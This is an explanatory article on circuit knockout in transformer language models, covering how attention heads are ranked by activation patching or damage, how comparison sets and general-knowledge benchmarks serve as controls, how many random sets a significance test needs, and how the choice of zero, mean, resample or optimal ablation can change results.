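# Circuit knockout: testing whether attention heads are necessary for a capability, with general-knowledge benchmarks as a control

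## What a knockout test asks

Circuit knockout tests which parts of a language model an ability depends on. Researchers choose a small group of the model's internal components, switch them off, and test the model on tasks that need the ability and tasks that should not. If performance drops sharply on the first kind and barely changes on the second, they take the components to be necessary for that ability in particular. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

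Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, used the method on step-by-step deduction. They identified about 3% of the attention heads (explained below) as specialised in retrieving the facts and rules a deduction needs. Then they knocked out their circuits and tested the models on two deduction benchmarks and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Deduction scores fell dramatically while the MMLU score fell only slightly, which they took to confirm the "importance and generality" of the circuits for deductive reasoning. But importance and generality are separate claims, and it is far from obvious that one experiment can support both.

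### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts "which token is statistically most likely to follow" (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). It produces a long answer by doing this repeatedly, adding one token each time. To make each prediction, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in some large ones) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

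Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information as a head's fundamental action. For the model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", some head has to bring that name to the last position. The second part is a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

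Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and the running total that results goes by the name of the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a layer's output at one token position as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

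$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_H) + m$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is the running total entering the layer, $a_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $m$ is the vector that the MLP computes from $x_{\text{in}}$ plus all the heads' vectors and adds to the total. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

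The heads' terms add up, so removing a head means dropping its term from the sum. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term by a switch $\xi_h$ that is either 1 or 0. Setting $\xi_3 = 0$ removes the third head's term. The other heads in that layer add exactly what they added before, since none of them depends on the others.

Later parts of the model depend on what a head adds to the residual stream. In a simplified example with single numbers in place of vectors, the stream arrives at 2, one head adds 1, another adds 3, and the MLP adds the amount, if any, by which its input exceeds 4. The MLP receives 6 and adds 2, so the layer's output is 8. Without the second head, the MLP receives 3 and adds nothing, so the output is 3. Removing a term worth 3 has lowered the output by 5. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not)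 Linear* explains that the contributions add up, but after an intervention every later layer changes its own contribution in non-linear ways. A knockout therefore measures a head's own term plus that term's effect on what later parts of the model add.

### Necessary and sufficient

The usual definition of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats a model as a graph, where nodes are components and edges are the information flowing between them. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. A knockout, or ablation, turns off a set of nodes while the other computations keep running. To knock out an attention head, researchers replace its output with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input, so that the head contributes nothing specific to the prompt.

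A knockout can test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a task. The circuit is necessary if performance falls when researchers knock it out and leave the rest of the model unchanged. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they knock out everything else. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of simple propositional logic in the Mistral and Gemma models, runs both tests. It first feeds the chosen heads activations from an altered prompt and checks whether the answer changes, then does the same to everything outside the circuit and checks that the answer stays the same.

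Showing that a component is necessary doesn't show that it is sufficient, or vice versa, as a lamp with two switches illustrates. If the switches are wired in series, the lamp lights only when both are closed, so each switch is necessary but neither is sufficient. If they are wired in parallel, closing either one lights the lamp, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe these cases as an AND gate and an OR gate. They note that both can occur in real transformers, where a later head that depends on an earlier one resembles the series wiring and redundant backup heads resemble the parallel wiring.

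The parallel lamp also shows that whether a part is necessary depends on which other parts still work. Opening both switches turns the lamp off, so the pair is necessary even though neither switch is necessary alone. When the model did as well without a head, Michel and colleagues called the head redundant "given the rest of the model", which leaves open what would happen if other heads were removed too.

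Attention heads can also be necessary for a capability without being its specific mechanism. Knocking them out may damage the model more generally, just as cutting a house's mains cable turns off every appliance, not only the lamp. The quickest way to check for this is to test whether scores on general-knowledge benchmarks fall too.

### The two-by-two comparison

A control task helps show whether removing heads harms the capability being tested or the model in general. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses the term "behavioral necessity question" for the question of how benchmark performance changes without the contribution of a given set of heads. It is easy to read too much into a drop in performance, because removing enough heads of almost any kind hurts a model. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*,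 Mishra (2026) pruned heads from four small models while protecting those that a causal ranking placed highest. Accuracy on school mathematics problems held up at first, then dropped sharply, reaching half its original level once 12 to 15% of the heads were gone.

So the test needs a second control, a comparison set of other heads that researchers remove in the same way. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, the comparison set contains as many heads as the target set, drawn at random from outside it, with five repeats of the draw. Two sets of heads and two kinds of task make four measurements. If the discovered heads serve only the target ability, the results should look like this:

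| | Target task (such as deduction) | Control task (such as general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovered heads removed** | Large fall | Little or no change |
| **Comparison heads removed** | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Suppose instead that removing the discovered heads hurts performance on both tasks, while removing the comparison heads hurts neither. The discovered heads clearly matter, but they aren't specific to the capability being tested. They do something both tasks need, such as reading the question or producing an answer in the right format.

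If accuracy on both tasks collapses no matter which heads are removed, the model cannot tolerate losing that many, and the experiment has revealed little about the discovered heads. Results on the target task alone can be enough to reveal this problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares removing heads that have an assigned role in logical reasoning with removing random heads that have none. In the Qwen3 models, accuracy was consistently much lower after removing the heads with assigned roles than after removing random ones. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases.

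In a more deceptive pattern, the target task gets worse whichever heads are removed, and the control task never does. This happens when the target task is simply more fragile, perhaps because it needs many steps in a row to go right where the control needs one. The top row of the table then looks exactly like a success. A researcher who never filled in the bottom row would wrongly report a specialised circuit, because even an excellent general-knowledge benchmark can't replace the test on comparison heads.

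If knocking out the discovered heads lowers no scores, those heads may not contribute to the task, or other components may be compensating for their loss, and the table doesn't show which. If knocking out the comparison heads hurts the target task more than knocking out the discovered ones, the most likely problem is the procedure that selected the heads.

Knockout results tend to be less clear-cut in practice. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports knockouts in a model with 1,920 heads, scored on mathematics problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were the "receiver heads" the study had singled out or control heads, and removing 256 caused only a small drop. Removing 512, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy to 28% when they were receiver heads and to 37% when they were control heads. This nine-point difference is statistically significant (p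 = .02), but it is the only part of the drop that is evidence about receiver heads in particular, since the rest also occurs when the same number of control heads are removed.

### From lesions to circuits

The reasoning is much older than language models. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when injury destroys it, and geneticists disable a single gene in an animal to see what goes wrong. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare their approach to the study of patients with brain injuries. Language models are much more practical to study this way than patients or animals because the damage is reversible and the experimenter can repeat it on the same model as often as necessary. Olsson and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers.

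*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that early interpretability studies plotted which tokens each head attended to and treated the plots as explanations. After critics showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions, researchers turned to intervening on the heads directly, as in ablation.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model by removing, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. They also checked whether the same heads mattered on a second test set drawn from a different kind of text. They found a correlation above 0.5 and described the most important heads as "universally" important. But both test sets measured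 translation, so the comparison could not distinguish a head that matters for every task from one that matters only for translation.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model. This lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be pruned were specialists, such as those that attend to a neighbouring word or link a verb to its subject. This was not quite a knockout test as described here, because the encoder kept training during the pruning and could adapt to the missing heads, so some of the heads it learned to do without may still be necessary to the original encoder.

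Both of those studies started from the heads and looked for what they did, whereas Olsson and colleagues started from a proposed mechanism. An induction head looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so after "Mary Smith … Mary" it makes "Smith" more likely. When they knocked such heads out of small models, the models became much worse at using earlier context to improve later predictions. They describe their evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

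Wang and colleagues applied knockouts to an entire circuit. Their task was the sentence about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, should complete with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the remaining one. With the other heads knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This is only qualified evidence that the circuit is sufficient, because the MLPs stayed on throughout and the model could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer removed. In a test of necessity, knocking out all the main name-copying heads surprisingly reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for them.

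Those knockouts measured performance on one kind of sentence, which suited a claim about how the model completes such sentences. To show that some heads serve deduction in particular, researchers need evidence from tasks that are not deduction, and they have used public benchmarks to get it. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. ProntoQA consists of synthetic puzzles in which the model must chain rules about invented categories. In ProofWriter, the model is given a short list of facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) reproduces one such rule, "All rough, blue things are nice". GSM8K, the benchmark in Mishra's pruning experiments, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems.

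## Choosing the heads to remove and the heads to compare them with

A model with 1,000 attention heads contains more than $10^{23}$ different sets of ten, which is too many to test. Researchers instead score every head, knock out the highest-scoring ones, and then knock out other heads for comparison. The test can mislead if the ranking is biased, which exaggerates the damage from removing the chosen heads, or if the comparison heads are badly chosen, which understates the damage that removing any heads would cause.

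### Activation patching

A standard way to score heads is activation patching, which measures how much of a correct answer one head can restore. It needs two prompts that match except in the detail that decides the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" and run the model three times:

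1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researchers store each head's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt and they record the probability of "Paris", which should be low.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but they replace one head's output with the stored one and record the probability of "Paris" once more.

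Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.22 in the patched run. The head's indirect effect on this pair of prompts is then 0.20. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives the average indirect effect of head $h$:

$$\text{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P_{\text{patched},h}(r_i) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_i)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct answer to the $i$-th clean prompt. Repeating the third run for every head produces the ranking.

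Many studies use a logit difference instead of the probability. This is the right answer's score minus the rival answer's score ("Paris" minus "Rome"). They usually divide the change caused by patching by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, patching the head restores 2 of the 8 points, or 25%.

These details affect which heads rank highest. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, corrupting the prompts either by swapping one name for another or by adding random noise to the name's vector. They counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by probability, swapping names found three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name and neither of the two that detect it.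 Adding noise found two of the suppressing heads and one of the detecting heads. It also made one head look harmful to the task, although earlier evidence showed that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally receives, and they recommend swapping tokens and measuring logit differences.

Patching detected at most one of the three main name-copying heads under either corruption, whether the measure was probability or logit difference. So a head's absence from the top of such a ranking is weak evidence that the circuit doesn't use it.

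### Ranking heads by damage

The obvious alternative is to remove each head in turn and rank the heads by how far the score falls, as Michel and colleagues did with their translation model. If $S$ is the score on the target task, a head's damage is:

$$D(h) = S(\text{full model}) - S(\text{model without } h)$$

The two methods can rank the same head very differently. For example, a head that marks where the question ends has nearly the same output whether the question is about the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, so patching it has almost no effect, but removing it could still ruin the answer. Conversely, patching a head may restore the answer even though removing it has little effect, because other heads can take over its work.

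Patching therefore favours heads that carry the information that differs between the two prompts, while ranking heads by the damage their removal causes also selects heads that are used for many tasks. This makes patching the better starting point for a claim about one capability. The knockout also provides new evidence after patching, because the patching ranking hasn't already measured the effect of removal.

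Some rankings use only attention patterns, with no intervention on the model. The receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* are those whose attention concentrates most sharply on a few earlier sentences of the model's own reasoning. This ranking was reasonably stable, with scores from one half of the problems correlating at 0.67 with scores from the other half. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) looks for induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A head qualifies if it gives that token at least 50 times the attention the token would get if attention were spread evenly. Attention patterns take little compute to measure, but they can't establish that a head matters to the output, so that evidence has to come from the knockout that follows.

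### Testing on fresh data

Ranking heads by how much their removal lowers the score tends to overstate their importance if the final test uses the same questions. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, none of which matters for the task, and that removing any one of them shifts the score by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten heads whose removal looks most harmful will show an average loss of just over 5 points. Removing all ten would probably also lower the score on the same questions, because the heads were chosen for their chance losses on those questions. On new questions the average loss would be zero.

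The bias is smaller when some heads do matter, but it doesn't disappear. The top of the list will include both important heads and heads that ranked high by chance, so the measured damage from removing them will be too large. The comparison heads weren't chosen for how much their removal hurt performance on those questions, so their measured damage isn't inflated in the same way. The gap between the two sets will therefore be too large as well.

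The remedy is to rank the heads on one set of questions and test them on another. This matters less when heads are ranked by patching than by damage, but patching scores are noisy too. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by patching on 20 prompts and tested their removal on another 20. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the knockouts on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task. Using different tasks makes the test harder, because heads that matter only for the ranking tasks would fail it.

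Test results can also influence the choice of heads when researchers use them to set a cut-off. Xu chose the 50-fold threshold after finding that removing every head above it reduced induction accuracy in one model, Pythia 410M, to zero. Only the results for other models can therefore serve as a test of the threshold. Xu also advises researchers with several candidate circuits to accept the one whose removal does the most damage relative to removing random heads. Anyone who follows this advice needs to test the chosen circuit on new data, because it was selected for its margin over random heads in the original data.

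### How many heads to remove

Researchers seldom know in advance how many heads to remove. If they remove too few, the rest of the circuit may still perform the task, and if they remove too many, the model breaks down whichever heads they pick. They can test a range of sizes by removing heads cumulatively from the top of the ranking, doing the same with comparison heads, and plotting the score at each step as a damage curve.

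Yang and colleagues drew such curves for Llama3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, in arbitrary words, and a third for the model to finish. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", the correct completion of "iron moss" is "iron". The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

Their patching step used a pair of prompts. The first follows the pattern ABA and ends in "iron moss", so the answer is "iron". The second follows ABB and ends in "moss iron", so the answer is also "iron". A head that carries the word itself carries the same word in both prompts. But if a head carries the rule, moving its output from the second prompt into the first should make the model repeat the second word and answer "moss", which is wrong for both prompts. They scored each head by how far it shifted the logits from "iron"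 towards "moss". A second test, which kept the rule the same and swapped the words, found heads that carry the word.

The rankings identified three groups of heads. Heads in early layers convert words into abstract roles, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in late layers retrieve the word that fills it. For each group, removing heads from the top of the ranking quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing control heads had the same effect only after nearly every head in the model had been removed.

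In *Thought Anchors* the curves lie much closer together. The model solved 64.1% of the test problems when intact, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.0% to 72.1%. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the study chose 32 that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, so scores had room to move in both directions. It ran each problem 16 times. Removing 256 and 512 heads gave these results:

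| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Receiver heads removed | Control heads removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% | 3.9 points |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% | 9.6 points |

The significant gap at 512 heads ($t(31) = 2.55$) remains, at 29% against 39%, when responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer are excluded. At 256 heads, removing receiver heads loses 15.3 points and removing control heads loses 11.4, a ratio of 1.34. At 512, the losses are 36.4 and 26.8 points, a ratio of 1.36. Receiver heads look about a third more important than their neighbours at both sizes, and the larger removal makes the difference easier to detect. This suggests a less dramatic effect than the study's claim that the importance of receiver heads "emerges" when many heads are removed.

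If a task depends on only a few heads, accuracy should fall after the first few are removed. Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads, predicted the right token on 3.7% of Xu's induction prompts. Removing three heads lowered this to 0.85%, eight to 0.10% and eleven to zero. In OLMo 1B, another open model, removing two heads was enough to bring accuracy to its lowest level. But both models had very low accuracy before any heads were removed. OLMo 1B got only 1% of 2,000 prompts right, so the knockout reduced its correct answers from 20 to one.

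Each point on a damage curve is another chance to find a large gap. Picking the point with the largest gap afterwards is another way of selecting on the test result, so researchers should either fix the set size in advance or report the whole curve.

### When two kinds of head overlap

A ranking can also select heads that matter for the capability, but not because of the property it ranks by. If two properties tend to occur in the same heads, ranking by one will select heads that matter because of the other.

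Yin and Steinhardt found a case of this in few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had attributed this ability to induction heads, while a rival explanation attributed it to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To score a head as a function-vector head, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then used activation patching, replacing the head's output with its average over intact prompts instead of a single stored output, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

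They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. As the knockouts grew from 1% to 20% of all heads, the two sets shared more members, so knocking out one group also removed more of the other.

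In the first round of knockouts, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which seemed to support the older explanation. In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared any that were in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Sparing the top induction heads while removing function-vector heads made much less difference, and accuracy still fell substantially. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that were also function-vector heads.

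Excluding shared heads weakens a set by removing some of its highest scorers. This alone is unlikely to explain the loss of effect, because the function-vector set lost its shared heads too. The result is also specific to accuracy on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts text late in a passage than early in it, which is the measure behind the older explanation. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters.

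The same overlap affects the interpretation of Yang and colleagues' results. Scores for their middle group, which they call symbolic induction heads, correlated at only 0.13 with scores for ordinary induction heads, so the two groups are not the same. The correlation with function-vector scores was 0.82, and they concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads were "essentially the same set of attention heads". If so, removing them should harm many kinds of few-shot tasks. Yang and colleagues measured the damage only on ABA and ABB patterns, so their knockout shows that the heads are necessary for that task, but not whether they serve abstract rules in particular.

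### Comparison sets, from loose to strict

The simplest comparison set is a uniform random sample of the remaining heads. It controls only for the number of heads removed. Function-vector heads, for example, tend to sit slightly deeper in the model than induction heads, whereas a uniform sample spreads over every layer. If removing the target heads does more harm than removing the sample, the reason may be that some layers are more sensitive than others.

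Drawing as many control heads as target heads from each layer controls for differences between layers. *Thought Anchors* did this because receiver heads cluster in late layers. At 512 heads, receiver heads made up more than half of some layers, leaving too few other heads to match them. In those layers the study used the heads with the lowest receiver scores as controls, so some heads belonged to both sets. This overlap makes the gap between the two sets' effects look smaller, while picking the lowest scorers probably makes it look larger.

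For controls, Yang and colleagues always used the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. This choice tends to widen the measured gap, because those are the heads that the ranking marks as least relevant. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, removed heads from the top of a ranking, from the bottom and at random in Google's Gemma3-12B-IT. Removing the top heads lowered accuracy most and removing the bottom heads lowered it least, with random removal in between. Yang and colleagues' curves are so far apart that using random heads would probably not have closed the gap, but we can't tell from their controls how much of it would remain.

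Layer matching can also be too strict. OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active at a time, scored 4.8% on Xu's induction prompts. Removing its four induction heads reduced the score to zero, and removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%. By itself, this is weak evidence for a special circuit. Xu attributes the result to other heads in those layers that do similar work. That may be right, but Xu's explanation came after the result, so it would need its own test, such as a second control that excludes heads with any sign of induction.

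A still stricter comparison set would match heads on general importance. A researcher would remove each head alone, record how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text, and pair each target head with another whose removal does similar damage. This controls for the possibility that the target set includes universal heads, whose removal damages many unrelated tasks. A random comparison set would often miss such heads.

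Xu didn't match heads in this way, but one experiment comes close to showing what that would look like. A model with 51 million parameters learned to read short stories and recall a code word mentioned earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer appeared to do the recalling. In the table of results, a higher loss means the model predicted story text less well.

| First-layer heads removed | Code words recalled | Loss on stories |
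|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four control heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the chosen heads worsens story prediction by almost the same amount as removing the control heads, so the two sets are about equally important in general. Only the chosen heads affect recall. This is the pattern the two-by-two comparison is designed to detect, with story prediction as the control task, and it is much clearer than any result in the larger models.

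The bottom row of the table shows the damage from removing every head in the layers that contain the target set. This is an upper bound rather than a control in the usual sense, because it includes the target heads. It shows how much of those layers' contribution comes from the chosen heads. Here the four heads cause 69.2 of the 71.4 points lost, or 97%, so the other twelve add almost nothing to recall, although the model needs them to predict stories. If the four heads had caused only a third of the loss, the circuit would most likely be incomplete.

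### How many random sets a test needs

Many studies draw one random set and treat its score as the damage that any removal does. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed one random set matched to a group of eleven induction heads, and accuracy on the induction prompts rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more draws averaged 8%, with scores from 0.65% to 28.3%. A researcher who had drawn only the first set might have concluded that its heads suppress induction, but follow-up experiments found no consistent mechanism behind the 36%. Drawing only the lowest-scoring set would have shown a random removal reducing the model's accuracy by five sixths.

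With several random sets, the calculation is simple. Suppose the target set is nothing special. It is then just one more random draw, and among $n$ random sets plus the target set, each is equally likely to do the most damage. The probability that the target set comes out worst by luck is $1/(n+1)$. More generally, if $b$ of the random sets do at least as much damage as the target set, then:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

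With $n$ random sets, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, however large the effect. The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with 3 sets, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* uses five random draws, so its p-value can be no lower than 1/6, or about 0.17.

In Pythia 1B, removing the eleven induction heads took accuracy to zero, while removing any of the nine random sets left it higher. That gives $p = 0.1$. Removing the induction heads also did more damage than removing any of the nine random sets in OLMo 1B and in OLMoE. If the three models count as independent tests, the probability of this happening in all three by chance is one in a thousand, which is much stronger evidence than any one model provides.

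Some researchers prefer to report how many standard deviations the target set's score is from the random average, which needs fewer draws. This works badly when the random scores are skewed. In Pythia 1B, the eight additional draws have a mean of 8.0% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so a score of zero looks unremarkable at only one standard deviation below the mean, even though no random set scored that low.

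A p-value can also account for the wrong source of random variation. The t-test in *Thought Anchors* treats its 32 problems as the sample, so it indicates whether the gap would recur on other problems, not whether it would recur with other control heads. Comparing the target set with many random sets of heads would test that.

Running 99 knockouts on a full benchmark takes a lot of compute. Researchers can reduce this by scoring the random sets on a smaller sample of the target task and running the long benchmarks on only a few of them. Testing several set sizes takes more compute still. A researcher who tests five sizes and wants an overall error rate of 0.05 can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each test then has to reach 0.01, which requires 99 random sets for each size.

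### Formal tests of a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into statistical tests. They define circuits by their edges, the connections between heads and MLPs, and score a damaged model by how far its performance on the task departs from the intact model's. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, built into a model by hand so that the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: an induction circuit, the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, one that picks a year later than the one in the prompt, and one that completes documentation for Python code.

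The partial necessity test is the closest to an ordinary knockout. It compares removing the circuit with removing each of 100 random circuits of the same size. To pass, the circuit's removal must do more damage than the removal of at least 90% of all such random circuits, with 95% confidence. If the true figure were exactly 90%, removing the circuit would do more damage in 95 or more of the 100 comparisons about 5.8% of the time, and in 96 or more about 2.4% of the time, so the circuit needs at least 96 to pass. Even a circuit whose removal did more damage in every comparison would need at least 29 comparisons, since $0.9^{28}$ is still above 0.05.

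All four circuits from trained models passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from outside the circuit under test. When they drew from the whole model, so that random circuits could include parts of the circuit under test, the code-documentation circuit failed. The result of a knockout test can depend on whether the comparison sets may overlap with the target.

Two of their other tests are harder for a circuit to pass. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the model's remaining performance still varies from prompt to prompt with the intact model's. If it does, something relevant to the task has survived. Of the four trained circuits, only the induction circuit passed. A circuit passes when the test finds no dependence, which can also happen because the test is too weak to detect it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test would miss a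 real dependence.

The minimality test checks for parts of a circuit that contribute nothing. A knockout can't detect them, because adding useless heads to a set that already destroys the task leaves the result unchanged. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, measure how much changes when they remove it again, and check whether removing any of the circuit's own edges has as little effect. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit both failed the test. Removing about 20% of the edges in the first and 50% in the second had little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the full model.

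When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from an altered prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either of those same two circuits alone. The anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead.

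## Choosing how to switch a head off

Switching a head off means choosing a value to replace its output. Even removing the head's term from the residual stream is equivalent to setting it to zero. The choice of value can change the result, as Shi and colleagues' anomaly suggests.

### Four replacement values

Suppose head $h$ has the output $a_h(x)$ on prompt $x$, and researchers replace this output with a value $r$. The four main methods differ only in where $r$ comes from:

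| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $r = 0$ | What if the head were silent? |
| Mean ablation | $r = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[a_h(x')]$ | What if it carried no information about this prompt? |
| Resample ablation | $r = a_h(x')$ | What if it carried another prompt's information? |
| Optimal ablation | $r = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x[L(M_{h \leftarrow c}(x), M(x))]$ | What if its output were the constant that does least harm? |

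Here $x'$ is a random prompt from the same set. $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{h \leftarrow c}(x)$ is the prediction with the head's output held at $c$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson (2024) introduced the fourth method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They start the constant at the mean and use gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that reduce the damage.

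None of the four values depends on $x$, so the head can't pass on anything about the prompt. Counterfactual ablation instead uses the head's output from an altered version of the same prompt. If the altered prompt changes only the names in a sentence, the head still carries accurate information about everything else. This suits a test of how the model handles names, but it doesn't remove the head's whole contribution.

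### When zeroing looks like necessity

Heads often have an output that is far from zero on average. *Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$, while zero ablation also removes $\mu_h$. For example, suppose a head outputs about 5 on every input, varying by 1 in either direction for reasons unrelated to the task. The task is to say whether a statement is true, and half the statements are. Other heads add 10 to the residual stream for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A later MLP makes the model answer "true" if the total exceeds 12.

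| Replacement | Total for true statements | Total for false statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 to 16 | 4 to 6 | 100% |
| Zero | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean | 15 | 5 | 100% |
| Resample | 14 to 16 | 4 to 6 | 100% |

Replacing the head's output with any constant between 3 and 12 also gives 100% accuracy, so optimal ablation does no damage either. Only zeroing lowers accuracy, because it gives the MLP totals of 10 and 0, which never came up in training. The model then answers "false" every time and accuracy drops to chance, which wrongly suggests that the head does the reasoning.

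The model needs the 5, but a fixed number would work just as well as the head's output, so the head doesn't help the model work out whether a statement is true.

The damage also depends on which threshold the MLP happened to learn in training. With a threshold of 8 instead of 12, the intact model would give the same answers, and zeroing the head would do no harm. Suppose deduction goes through an MLP with a threshold of 12 and general knowledge through another with a threshold of 8. Zeroing the head would ruin deduction and spare general knowledge, although the head carries no information relevant to either. Random comparison heads might not expose the mistake, because many of them could have average outputs close to zero. Choosing comparison heads whose average outputs are about as large as those of the target heads would help.

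### Removing information and inserting it

Mean and resample ablation can also give misleading results. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later layers use. Spoofing inserts false information that either makes the prompt look like a different one or conflicts with the other heads' outputs.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the component instead carried the other input's value, the model would give the wrong answer a probability of 1. Their measure of damage, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although the component is equally important in both.

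A test of necessity should measure deletion, so Li and Janson argue for the replacement that increases loss the least. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Suppose that holding a head's output at 4, 5 or 6 causes losses of 3, 1 and 2, respectively. Resampling equally among these outputs causes an average loss of 2, while the constant 5 causes a loss of 1. Both replacements give the model the same information about the prompt, so the extra loss of 1 from resampling must come from spoofing.

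The mean would be the best constant to replace a head's output with if later layers responded linearly to the head and damage were measured as squared error, but real models are highly non-linear. If a head outputs 4 for false statements and 6 for true ones, it never outputs the mean of 5, and later layers may respond to that value unpredictably.

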